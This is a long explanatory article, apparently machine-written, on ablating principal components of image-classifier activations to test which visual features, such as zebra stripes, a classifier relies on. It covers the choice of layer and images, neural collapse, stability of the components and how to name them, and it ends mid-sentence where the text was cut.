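# Ablating principal components of concept representations to test which features a neural classifier relies on

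## Activations, principal components and what it means to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph as input and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra", "horse" or "ostrich". People usually judge a classifier by how often the label is right, but this doesn't show which features of the photograph the label depended on. A photograph of a zebra contains stripes, but also hooves, an upright mane, a horse-shaped body and, quite often, dry grass, so a classifier might predict "zebra" without needing the stripes.

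One way to find out is to interfere with the network while it runs. The network computes long lists of numbers between receiving the photograph and producing a label. If a direction in those numbers represents the stripes, an experimenter can remove it, let the rest of the network run, and check whether the label is still "zebra" and, if not, what it has become. This removal is called ablation, and the candidate directions come from a statistical method called principal component analysis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer that a brain region helps produce a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour.

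The zebra question goes back at least to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), in which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues asked how sensitive a "zebra" prediction is to stripes. They found the direction inside the network that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures, then calculated how fast the zebra score rises for a tiny step in that direction. Ablation takes a large step instead, so the two methods can give different results. If the zebra score has already levelled off, a tiny step changes almost nothing, while removing the stripes altogether may lower the score sharply.

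### From a photograph to a class score

The first layer of a neural network turns an image's pixel values into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the numbers from earlier layers into a new list. The list a layer produces for an image is the image's activation vector at that layer, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. In many classifiers, each layer's numbers form a grid w positions wide and h high, with c numbers at each position. Researchers can join all w × h × c numbers into one vector, as Kim and colleagues do, or treat the c numbers at each position as a separate activation vector.

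A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A thousand zebra photographs therefore produce a cloud of a thousand points, and that cloud is the concept representation of "zebra" at the layer.

The final step is the simplest one. In a standard classifier the penultimate layer produces an activation vector a, and a linear map converts it into one score per class:

z_k = w_k · a + b_k

Here w_k is a list of learned weights for class k, and b_k is a constant. The score z_k is the logit of class k. Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

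p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If zebra has a logit of 9 and horse has 6, zebra is exp(3), or about 20, times as probable as horse. An ablation that lowers both logits by 4 does not change that ratio, but one that lowers only the zebra logit by 4 makes horse more probable, because zebra's logit is then 5 and horse's is still 6.

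Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, describe a classifier as a function that maps an image to a vector, followed by a second function that maps the vector to a class. In ablation, the experimenter runs the first function as usual, edits the vector, and runs the second function on the edited vector.

### Principal components

Jiang, Baek and Kolter choose principal components, rather than single neurons, as the directions to remove. They argue that neurons carry overlapping information and that a single feature may be spread over many neurons.

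Start with the activation vectors a_1, …, a_n of n images, say a mixture of horses and zebras. Their average is μ. Subtracting μ from every vector centres the cloud on the origin, and the covariance matrix then summarises its shape:

C = (1/n) Σ (a_i − μ)(a_i − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of C give the variance of each neuron, and the other entries show how pairs of neurons rise and fall together. For any direction u of length one, the variance of the cloud along u is uᵀCu. The direction with the largest variance turns out to satisfy

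C v = λ v

which makes v an eigenvector of C. Its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. That direction is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on until there are d of them.

The activations of two neurons can be drawn as a scatter plot with one dot per image. If the dots form a long thin ellipse rising from lower left to upper right, the first principal component points along the length of the ellipse and the second points across it. For example, if each neuron has variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 9 and 1, so the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. It runs at 45 degrees, with equal weight on both neurons, so examining one neuron at a time would not reveal it.

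The component score of an image says how far its activation vector lies from the mean along a given component:

s_k = v_k · (a − μ)

If the mean is (10, 6) and an image has the activation vector (12, 10), the vector differs from the mean by (2, 4). Its score is about 4.2 on the long axis and −1.4 on the short axis, if the short axis points down and to the right. The sign is arbitrary because v and −v are equally good eigenvectors, so a positive score need not mean "more" of anything.

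This change of axes loses no information, because the mean plus all d components, each multiplied by its score, equals the original activation vector exactly. This makes components convenient to ablate, since the experimenter can delete one term of the sum, or set its score to the average value (mean ablation), without changing the other terms.

### Reliance is a claim about what would have happened

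A visual feature is any property visible in an image, such as stripes, pointed ears or a grassy background. Feature reliance is the degree to which a prediction would change if the network could not use a given feature. For example, if a prediction relied on stripes, the label would have been different, or its score lower, had the network been unable to use them.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this way of thinking to the philosopher David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed. The philosopher David Lewis formalized the idea in 1973, saying that an event E causally depends on C when E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. The second condition is hard to check in history or medicine because nobody can rerun events without C, but anyone with a copy of a network can rerun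 it on the same image with one thing changed. Because a network outputs scores, dependence can also be a matter of degree. For example, the zebra logit may fall by 0.2 or by 12.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates reliance from cue preference, which is about which cue determines the prediction when two cues conflict. Suppose a classifier predicts "zebra" for the outline of a horse filled in with zebra stripes. The stripes outweighed the outline in that image, but the two cues agree in ordinary zebra photographs, and the classifier might label those just as well from the outline and mane. Reliance is also a property of one trained network with its weights fixed. A network trained from scratch on stripeless zebras would presumably learn to recognise them some other way, but that would be little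 evidence about whether the original network relies on stripes.

An experimenter can create the missing-stripes case by editing either the image or the network's activations. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppress shape, texture or colour in the image and measure how much accuracy falls. Editing the image gives the experimenter a fair idea of which feature is gone, but not of how its absence affected the label. Ablation removes an exactly known direction from the activations, and the experimenter then has to find out what that direction represented.

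### Readable, used, needed

Three statements about stripes sound alike, and each requires its own evidence:

- The stripes can be read from the activations. Someone who saw only the activation vectors could tell striped animals from plain ones.
- The network uses the stripes. The later layers draw on that information when they compute the zebra logit.
- The network needs the stripes. Without them the prediction would fail.

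Readability is the weakest of the three. Researchers usually test it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as a measure of whether information is available, which is separate from whether it has a causal role. For example, a network can compute the colour of the sky without using it.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, has a tiny example that pulls the statements apart. Let a layer consist of two numbers that both record the same fact, 1 for stripes and 0 for none. Jiang considers later layers that depend on one number or the other. Adding two further arrangements gives four cases, assuming that the zebra prediction has no other support:

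| The zebra logit depends on | Delete the first number | Delete both numbers |
|---|---|---|
| the first number only | prediction fails | prediction fails |
| the second number only | no change | prediction fails |
| the larger of the two | no change | prediction fails |
| neither | no change | no change |

The stripes are readable in all four cases, even after the first number is deleted. Deleting that number makes no difference in three of the cases, although in two of those three the network uses the stripes and cannot do without them. In the top row, the prediction fails even though the second number still carries the stripes. This shows that the network is fragile to the loss of one coordinate, but it doesn't test whether the network could manage without any information about stripes. The same caution applies to deleting a principal component, which is also a single direction.

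A classifier can also use a feature without needing it. Mueller borrows a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Because the bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, testing the rocks one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither contributed. Similarly, stripes and an upright mane could each be enough for the classifier to label an image "zebra", in which case ablating only one of them would leave the label unchanged.

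Whether a classifier needs a feature also depends on the images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, limits the inference from ablation to the conditions tested, because another feature might compensate on other inputs. For example, a classifier could need the stripes to recognize zebras seen from behind, but not when the head is visible.

None of this shows whether stripes alone are enough for a classifier to recognise a zebra. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A classifier might need stripes to recognise a zebra but still correctly label a striped sofa.

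### The two links

Principal component analysis works on numbers alone. It finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out, and a person who looks at the results decides to call one of them "stripes". Any claim that a classifier relies on stripes, when it rests on removing a component, therefore has two links to establish:

1. The visual feature moves the component score. Adding or removing stripes in the image, with the rest held as constant as possible, raises or lowers the score.
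2. The component score moves the prediction. Changing the score inside the network, with the image held constant, changes the logits.

If the first link is missing, we have found a direction that matters but mislabeled it. Zebra photographs tend to have both stripes and dry grass, so a component that separates zebras from horses might represent the grass rather than the stripes. If the second link is missing, the component may represent the stripes perfectly, but the later layers don't use it. This can happen even with a high-ranking component. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (Harley, Stinis and colleagues, 2023) cautions that much of the variance in a layer can be irrelevant to classification.

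Even both links together may not show that the prediction depends on the feature, because causal dependence is not always transitive. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. It would be odd to conclude that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, suppose stripes raise a component's score by 2, and each unit of score adds 1.5 to the zebra logit, for a gain of 3. If the same stripes also raise the score of another component that takes 3 off the logit, a zebra painted plain brown gets the same logit as a striped one. Both links hold, and ablating the first component alone would clearly lower the zebra logit, but the prediction does not depend on the stripes overall.

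Mueller's exception is a bottleneck, an intermediate point through which all the influence has to pass. The whole activation vector at a layer can be one, but a single component usually isn't, because influence can also pass through the hundreds of others. So it is worth removing the stripes from the image itself, where possible, and checking whether the logits shift as predicted from the ablation.

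Even if all of that works out, the experimenter knows only that the classifier uses the stripes, not how. Geiger and colleagues make this point with the simplest causal model that an ablation study can support. It has an input, an output and a variable for whether the concept has been erased, but no variable for the concept itself or its possible values. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, similarly treats ablation of language-model components as a way to find the parts that matter before anyone knows why they matter. Suppose one classifier's zebra logit rises steadily with the amount of striping, while another's jumps only when stripes and a horse-shaped body occur together. On ordinary zebra photographs, erasing the stripe concept lowers the logit in both. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to set the stripe score to a range of values,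 on animals of different shapes, and see how the logit changes.

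## Choosing the layer, the images and the variance to decompose

Principal component analysis returns a ranked list of directions for any collection of activation vectors, and the list depends on the collection. For a thousand photographs of horses, the first component might run from close-ups to distant herds. If a thousand photographs of zebras were added, it might run from horses to zebras instead. The experimenter therefore has to choose the images, the layer and the part of the variance to decompose before naming or removing any component, and some features can't appear at all if the choice is wrong.

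### Variance within classes and between them

Take one direction in activation space, and suppose that two horses have the values 1 and 3 along it while two zebras have 7 and 9. The overall mean is 5 and the variance is 10. The class averages, 2 and 8, have a variance of 9 around the overall mean. Each animal also lies 1 away from the average of its own class, which adds a variance of 1. The law of total covariance makes the same split in every direction at once:

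C_total = C_within + C_between

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, state this identity for the last layer of image classifiers. With equal numbers of images in each of K classes, the two parts are

C_within = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − μ_class(i))(a_i − μ_class(i))ᵀ

C_between = (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

where μ_k is the average activation vector of class k, its class mean, and μ is the average over all images.

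Within-class components are the eigenvectors of C_within, or of the covariance matrix of a single class. The components of the horse class describe how horse images differ from one another, so they can capture coat colour, pose, a rider or snow on the ground. This makes within-class components useful when looking for spurious features that only some images of a class have, such as the feeder in some hummingbird photographs.

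Within-class components also miss any feature that is equally strong in every image of the class. Suppose the network registers a horse-shaped body equally strongly in every horse photograph. That feature is part of the class mean, and no within-class component carries it, even if the prediction depends on it completely. Mean-ablating every within-class component at once would replace each horse's representation with the class mean, which still includes the body shape. At the penultimate layer the map to the logits is linear, so the logits of the class mean are the average logits of the horses, and the label would almost certainly still be "horse". Because the test never removed what all horses share, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the classifier needs no particular feature to recognise a horse.

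Between-class components, the eigenvectors of C_between, can capture features that classes share, but only if the comparison includes classes without them. Zebras and horses have much the same body shape, so if they are the only two classes, the shape is part of the overall mean and again has no variance. Adding ostriches and boats would make body shape vary between classes.

With only two classes there is a single between-class component, which points from one class mean to the other. If δ is the difference between the means and p is the fraction of images that are zebras, then

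C_between = p(1 − p) δδᵀ

This one direction combines everything that differs on average between the two sets of photographs, including stripes, mane and dry grass, so removing it would test whether the classifier needs these features as a group. The formula also shows why balancing the classes helps. In the example above, δ is 6 and the between-class variance is 9. If only a tenth of the images were zebras, the variance would be 3.24, and the component would fall in the ranking even though the network had not changed.

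Ready-made software usually decomposes C_total, which mixes the two kinds of variance, so a component's rank may not reflect how well it separates the classes. *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2025) gives a simulated two-class example in which three components have variances of 3.23, 2.06 and 1.01, and the last separates the classes best. Keeping only the top two would discard most of the class difference.

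When the classes fall into broad groups, the top components tend to follow the groups. *LiteEmbed* (2026), which adapts the image-and-text model CLIP to rare classes, ran the analysis on 75 classes of dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. The first component separated classes from different groups about five times as strongly as classes from the same group. Pairs within a group that were far apart on the second component were only 22% as far apart on the first. For horses and zebras, a mixture of animals, vehicles and buildings is probably a poor choice, because the leading component would mostly separate animals from everything else. A set of hoofed animals would be better, because the first few components could then capture differences among those animals.

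### Why ten classes give nine between-class components

The deviations of the K class means from the overall mean add up to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the others. They therefore span at most K − 1 dimensions, which limits the number of between-class components to K − 1 even if the layer has more neurons. The number of components also can't exceed the number of neurons. A ResNet18, a common image classifier with 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, can have at most 512 between-class components when it sorts images into 1,000 classes.

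An experiment in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) seems to show this limit. Yadav trained a ResNet18 to 86.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. He then kept only the highest-variance components of the penultimate layer, rebuilt the activation vectors from them and ran the final linear map as usual.

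| Components kept, out of 512 | Variance threshold | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 99% | −0.03 |
| 16 | 95% | −0.02 |
| 9 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 80% | −3.02 |
| 7 | 70% | −5.18 |

Deleting 503 components causes almost no loss, but deleting one more causes a loss of three points. When the experiment was repeated, the loss was 0.15 points with nine components left and 2.79 with eight. Two other networks also got sharply worse between nine components and eight. ResNet34 went from a loss of 0.02 points to one of 2.08, and DenseNet121 went from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 3.24.

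Yadav concludes that most dimensions are noise and doesn't connect the cliff to the number of classes, but the two may be related. Ten logits have nine independent differences, and the class probabilities depend only on those differences. Because the final map is linear, the probabilities depend on the activation vector along at most nine directions, and any change orthogonal to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the nine highest-variance components span nearly the same space as those nine directions, damage begins only with the 504th deletion.

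*When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features* (Moreau, Vassilev and Chen, 2021) cites earlier work that independently supports that "if". The earlier work found that, for ordinary inputs, the highest-variance components of the last layer are approximately combinations of the class logits. The spread of the variance is also consistent with this. Yadav measures it by the effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which would be exactly 9 if nine components shared all the variance equally. The three networks had values of 9.8, 9.2 and 10.0. But another ResNet18 in the same paper, trained to 94.39% accuracy, had an effective dimension of only 4.1, so nine equal components are not a general rule. Repeating the experiment with 100 classes would be a sharper test, since the cliff should then move to 99.

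Reducing to eight components lowers accuracy by only three points, probably because the class means stay distinct. Ten means spread through nine dimensions rarely coincide when projected onto eight. Some pairs move closer together, and the classifier mislabels images near the boundary between them.

The other 503 components may still clearly encode visual features such as pose or lighting, but the final map cannot use them. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that, when there are many more dimensions than classes, a plain measure of within-class variance can include variance that does not affect the classifier's output. A large within-class component at the penultimate layer may therefore have no effect on the prediction for purely geometric reasons.

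### What neural collapse does to within-class components

Training often continues after a network labels every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues followed this late phase in three types of network on seven image datasets, and found that the last layer's activations settle into a simple pattern they named neural collapse. The activations for each class cluster around their class mean, so C_within shrinks towards zero. The class means become equally far from the overall mean, and equally far from each other. The weights for each class line up with its class mean, and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

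This shape is a regular triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four, and a simplex in general. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which studies the same phenomenon in language models, notes that K classes need a layer of at least K − 1 dimensions to form a perfect simplex.

After collapse, PCA still returns a full list of within-class components, and each eigenvector has length one whether the variance along it is 100 or 0.0001. But mean ablation changes an activation vector only by its component score, so if all the scores are close to zero, ablation removes almost nothing. A null result would then be uninformative, because earlier layers may have used the rider or the snow to identify the class and left almost no trace of either by the last layer. Comparing the total variance in C_within with that in C_between before running any ablation would reveal this problem.

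How completely classes collapse in practice depends heavily on the dataset. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure the ratio of each class's spread to the length of its mean. The ratio averages about 0.00075 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and about 0.33 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs. They attribute the gap to ImageNet being a harder task and to differences in training. Ordinary training stops early and varies the images with random crops and flips, while Papyan and colleagues trained for hundreds of epochs without such variation. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) likewise found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 during training of normal length on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, or on CelebA, a dataset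 of faces. Within-class components are therefore still worth computing for many of the classifiers people would want to test.

A collapsed class can still have readable structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, one of which was "bird or horse", and trained a network on only the five merged labels. The last layer collapsed into five clusters, as expected. But each cluster contained two smaller ones, from which the researchers recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images. The activations therefore contain a readable difference between birds and horses that the network doesn't need, since it has to give both the same label.

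*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) gives a reason to be more careful with ordinary classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split the images of each class into random halves and compared summaries of how a layer's neurons correlate in each half. By the end of training, the disagreement between halves in the last hidden layer was 14 to 242 times its starting value, depending on the dataset. Part of the rise came from neurons that had stopped activating for some classes, but after a correction for this, most of the rise remained on three of the four datasets. The networks were plain fully connected ones, and the summaries are not principal components, so the result only suggests that within-class components may also become less repeatable. Yang and colleagues had built a large difference into each merged class, which may be why it was so easy to recover.

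The choice of images also matters. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and Yang and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about whether it extends to test images. Held-out photographs are the safer choice, partly because a classifier's reliance on a feature has consequences on images it wasn't trained on.

### Early layers and late layers

One way to avoid collapse is to decompose an earlier layer. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most hidden layers, usually more in deeper ones. Almost all the reduction in within-class variance happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening through every layer. So moving back one layer may not recover much within-class variance.

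In the same year, Harley and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a single network, layer by layer. They took a ResNet-18 with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and recorded the output of each of its eight blocks. They then trained three simple classifiers on the first few principal components of each output. One used the ten nearest training images, one picked the nearest class mean, and the third was a linear support vector machine. In blocks 6 to 8, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. Across the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level held only 20–40% of the variance.

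In the early blocks, the two distance-based classifiers gained nothing from components beyond the first hundred or so, but the linear classifier kept improving as components were added, up to the full set. Low-variance components in early layers therefore contain information about the class that an experimenter would miss by examining only the top ten.

These figures are hard to compare with Yadav's. Harley and colleagues trained new classifiers at each step, which could draw new boundaries in two or three dimensions, so they measured what information is readable. Yadav kept the network's own final map and therefore measured what that network uses. Harley and colleagues also rescaled every neuron to a variance of one before the decomposition. This stops a few high-variance neurons from dominating, but it changes the components and their shares of the variance. Anyone who ablates one of these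 components also has to undo the scaling before running the rest of the network.

A late layer has the advantage of a short, simple path to the logits. An early layer has more within-class variety, and colours or textures may not yet have merged into evidence for a class, but the effect of an ablation there passes through many non-linear layers. It makes sense to calculate C_within and C_between at several depths and choose the latest layer where the variation of interest remains.

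### One vector per image or one per position

For standard-sized ImageNet photographs, the last grid of activations before a ResNet18's penultimate layer has 7 × 7 positions with 512 numbers each. Joining them gives one vector of 25,088 numbers per image. Stripes on the left and stripes on the right then count as different patterns, and the covariance matrix has 25,088 × 25,088 entries.

Averaging over the 49 positions brings the vector back to 512 numbers and makes location irrelevant. It also dilutes small features. A neuron with an activation of 9.8 at five positions and 0 at the other 44 averages only 1.

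The third option is to treat every position as a separate vector. The law of total covariance applies again, this time with images in the role of classes:

C_positions = C_between images + C_within images

Averaging keeps the first term and discards the second. A decomposition by position keeps both, so it can find a feature that occupies one corner of nearly every photograph, such as an ear or a patch of sky. But the leading components may only separate animal from background. A thousand images give 49,000 vectors, but those from neighbouring positions in the same photograph are similar, so the sample is equivalent to far fewer independent observations.

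### How many images a stable component needs

The true covariance matrix describes all possible horse photographs, but the experimenter has to estimate it from a sample. If the sample has fewer images than the representation has dimensions, many components have an estimated variance of zero, and others may point in nearly arbitrary directions.

A standard model shows how bad this can be. Suppose one direction has variance λ, every other direction has variance 1, and γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of images. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the classical formula for the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated first component and the true one:

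cos²θ = (1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)), if λ > 1 + √γ

Below that threshold the cosine tends to zero, so the estimated component is unrelated to the true one. For a layer of 512 dimensions and 128 images, γ is 4 and the threshold is 3. A direction with five times the background variance is above the threshold, but the estimate is still about 52 degrees off. With 2,048 images the error falls to about 16 degrees. The formula holds for large samples in many dimensions, and real activations don't have equal variance in all the remaining directions, so these numbers are a rough guide.

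A few images can be enough to estimate the leading components when their variances are large. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, give an example with 56 lung samples and 2,530 gene measurements per sample, where the first three components clearly separate the tissue types. Their theorems show that, as the number of dimensions grows and the number of samples stays fixed, components with much larger variance than the rest can be recovered, but most of the other estimated components end up almost at right angles to the true ones.

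More images don't fully solve the problem when two components have nearly the same variance. If a cloud of points is circular in some plane, no direction in the plane has more variance than another, and the axes that PCA picks there are an accident of the sample. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the error for component j:

sin θ ≤ 2 × (error in the covariance matrix) / (gap between λ_j and its nearest neighbour)

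The error here is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. Suppose it is 0.5 and the top three variances are 10, 9.5 and 3. For the first component, the gap is 0.5 and the bound is 2, which is useless because a sine never exceeds 1. For the plane of the first two components, the gap is 6.5, and the version of the theorem for several components limits the plane's tilt to about 13 degrees. Jung and Marron reach the same conclusion for small samples: components with similar variances may be impossible to identify individually even though the space they span can be identified. In such a case, it is better to ablate the whole plane than to name its two axes separately.

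Neural collapse makes this worse for between-class components. When the class means form a perfect simplex, they have the same variance in every direction they span. With ten classes, all nine between-class variances are equal, so any nine perpendicular axes in that space fit equally well and "the third component" has no fixed meaning. Individual between-class components are meaningful only to the extent that a network departs from the simplex, for example by representing horses as closer to zebras than to trucks. Zhu and colleagues report such departures on ImageNet, where the angles between classes don't become equal.

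A simple check is to split the images into two random halves, run the decomposition on each and measure the angles between matching components. If a component's direction changes a lot between the halves but the plane it spans with another component barely changes, the ablation should test the whole plane.

### First components made of a few huge activations

A component can also be stable and still be useless for finding visual features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause was a small number of enormous values, concentrated in a few neurons and at a few positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of them were at the first position, and leaving it out cut the first component's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the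 share stayed at 99.7% even without the first position.

Such a component makes percentages of variance hard to interpret. If the first component holds 97% of the total, a second one with 1% holds a third of the remainder, even though 1% looks negligible. Delisle and Tan set the first component aside before studying the rest, and added it back when they ran the model.

They measured the problem in language models, so their results don't establish how common it is in image classifiers. But they cite earlier findings from vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In these networks, some background patches have unusually large activations, which the network reuses for internal computation. In a decomposition by position, a few such patches could dominate the first component, and someone might then label it "background". It helps to check which positions have the most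 extreme scores and repeat the analysis without them.

### Matching the decomposition to the question

| Question | Images and activations | What to decompose | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier need whatever separates zebras from horses? | Equal numbers of both, late layer | C_between, which has one component | Stripes, mane and grass are bundled together |
| Which features separate a family of related classes? | Equal numbers from many hoofed animals, late layer | C_between, with at most K − 1 components | Similar variances let the components rotate |
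| Does it use something that only some horses have, such as a rider? | Many held-out horse photographs, a layer with little collapse | The covariance of the horse class alone | The component may be invisible to the final map |
| Does it use something that every horse has? | Horses and classes that lack the feature | C_between | Within-class components miss the feature entirely |
| Does it use a small or local feature, such as an ear? | One vector per position, before the grid is averaged | C_positions | Animal against background, or a few huge activations, may come first |
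| How many directions does the final map need? | All classes, penultimate layer | C_total | High variance doesn't guarantee an effect on the logits |

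## Finding out which visual feature a component carries

The next step is to name the components. Suppose zebras score high on the second component of a set of hoofed animals. That component might represent stripes, an upright mane, dry grass or a mixture of these. The experimenter proposes a name by looking at images, then tries to show that the name is wrong.

### Proposing a name

The usual first step is to rank held-out photographs by component score and view the highest and lowest. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, applied PCA to early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. They describe the two ends of a component as opposite concepts, with the average activation vector in the middle. The ends can be opposites, such as close-ups and distant herds, but they can also be two features that rarely occur together.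 If horses with riders are seldom photographed in snow, one component might have riders at one end and snow at the other. The label "rider" would then be incomplete, and ablating the component would also remove information about snow.

The images at the extremes are a small sample. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, warns that the nine images that activate a neuron most may show only one of several features it responds to, and can leave it unclear which part of each image matters. Viewing images from further down the ranking helps with the first problem. For example, if the top row is all zebras but the next few rows include deckchairs and barcodes, "stripes" is a better name for the component than "zebra".

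For the second problem, the experimenter can map where in the image the score comes from. In a ResNet18 the penultimate layer is the average of a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors, so the component score is also an average:

s_k = (1/49) Σ_p v_k · (a_p − μ)

Here a_p is the activation vector at position p. The 49 terms map exactly how much each position contributes to the score. If a zebra photograph has a score of 2, the terms add up to 98, and ten positions on the animal's flank might contribute 90 of that. Cropping the image patches with the largest terms from many photographs then shows what those patches have in common. The map is coarse because each position in a late layer draws on a much larger area of the image than its own patch.

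The map is no longer exact if non-linear layers lie between the grid and the score. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, instead used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions of an image raise a score. They were naming 70 dimensions derived from the penultimate layer of VGG-16, another image classifier. The steps for naming these dimensions are much the same as for principal components, though they were not principal components themselves, since their values couldn't be negative and each object had high values on only a few.

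Researchers can also synthesise images that change a component's score. Dey and colleagues picked points along a component between its lowest and highest observed scores. For each point, they adjusted an image until the activation vectors at all positions pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector at that point. Ideally, one property changes gradually across the resulting series of images. Adjusting pixels directly produced images that looked like noise, so they instead adjusted the wave patterns that make up the image and shifted it slightly at each step. Mahner and colleagues searched for high-scoring images with StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates realistic pictures. These images are easier to recognise, but the search can only find features that the generator can draw.

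All these steps end with a person looking at pictures, and Dey and colleagues warn that people notice the changes they expect, so someone who hopes to find a stripe component will probably find one. Having several people label the images independently makes this less likely, provided they don't know which name the experimenter favours. Mahner and colleagues showed 12 people a grid of images for each dimension, with rows at falling percentiles, and let them give up to five labels. Two raters also sorted the dimensions into visual, semantic, mixed and unclear, and 8.57% of the VGG-16 dimensions came out as unclear. Allowing that answer seems important, because otherwise every component gets a name. Including a few random directions would show how readily the labellers find a theme where there may be none.

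In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues had five annotators group and name image regions that strongly activated a network, and found significant agreement between them. But annotators can agree on the wrong name. If every high-scoring photograph shows a zebra on dry grass, all five may write "stripes" for a component that represents the grass.

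Dey and colleagues took about two minutes to label each component, so labelling all 512 components of a ResNet18's penultimate layer would take about 17 hours.

### Checking the name on other images

A name that fits the top images may be too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron activates only for the dogs and the cat.

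| Proposed name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking only the top images gives the first column of numbers, where "pet" and "animal" get the same perfect score. The second column has the reverse problem, since "dog" scores as well as "pet". Only the last column identifies the right name. The framework also covers directions in activation space, so the same problems apply to components. The authors recommend measures that get worse when a name is too narrow or too broad, such as the correlation between the score and the presence of the feature. The images used for this check should be different from those that suggested the name.

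Plausible names often fail such checks. One of Mahner and colleagues' dimensions looked like "animal", but cages and wire mesh also had high values on it, and some animals had very low ones. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports a neuron first labelled "sideboard". Only about 21% of sideboard images brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation, so the researchers rejected that label and later confirmed "buffet" instead.

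Checking a name across a whole dataset requires people to label which images contain the feature, and they make mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that paid online raters were wrong about 13% of the time. These errors matter most for rare features. If a feature is present in 1% of images and raters independently make errors 13% of the time, Bayes' rule implies that a single "yes" is correct only about 6% of the time. When two raters both say "yes", they are right 31% of the time, and when three do, they are right 75% of the time.

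The same study compared five automatic naming methods on 200 neurons from two image classifiers. The average correlation between a name and the neuron's activation across all images was only 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the method. Rater errors lower these figures, as does comparing a yes-or-no label with a continuous activation, but most of the variation in a typical neuron's activation still had little to do with its name. The correlations for principal components could be higher or lower.

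### Changing only the proposed feature

Correlation can't separate stripes from grass if the two nearly always appear together. The more direct test is to change the proposed feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the component score follows:

Δs_k = v_k · (a_edited − a_original)

The mean cancels out. If zebras have high scores, three edits are enough to tell some of the candidate names apart:

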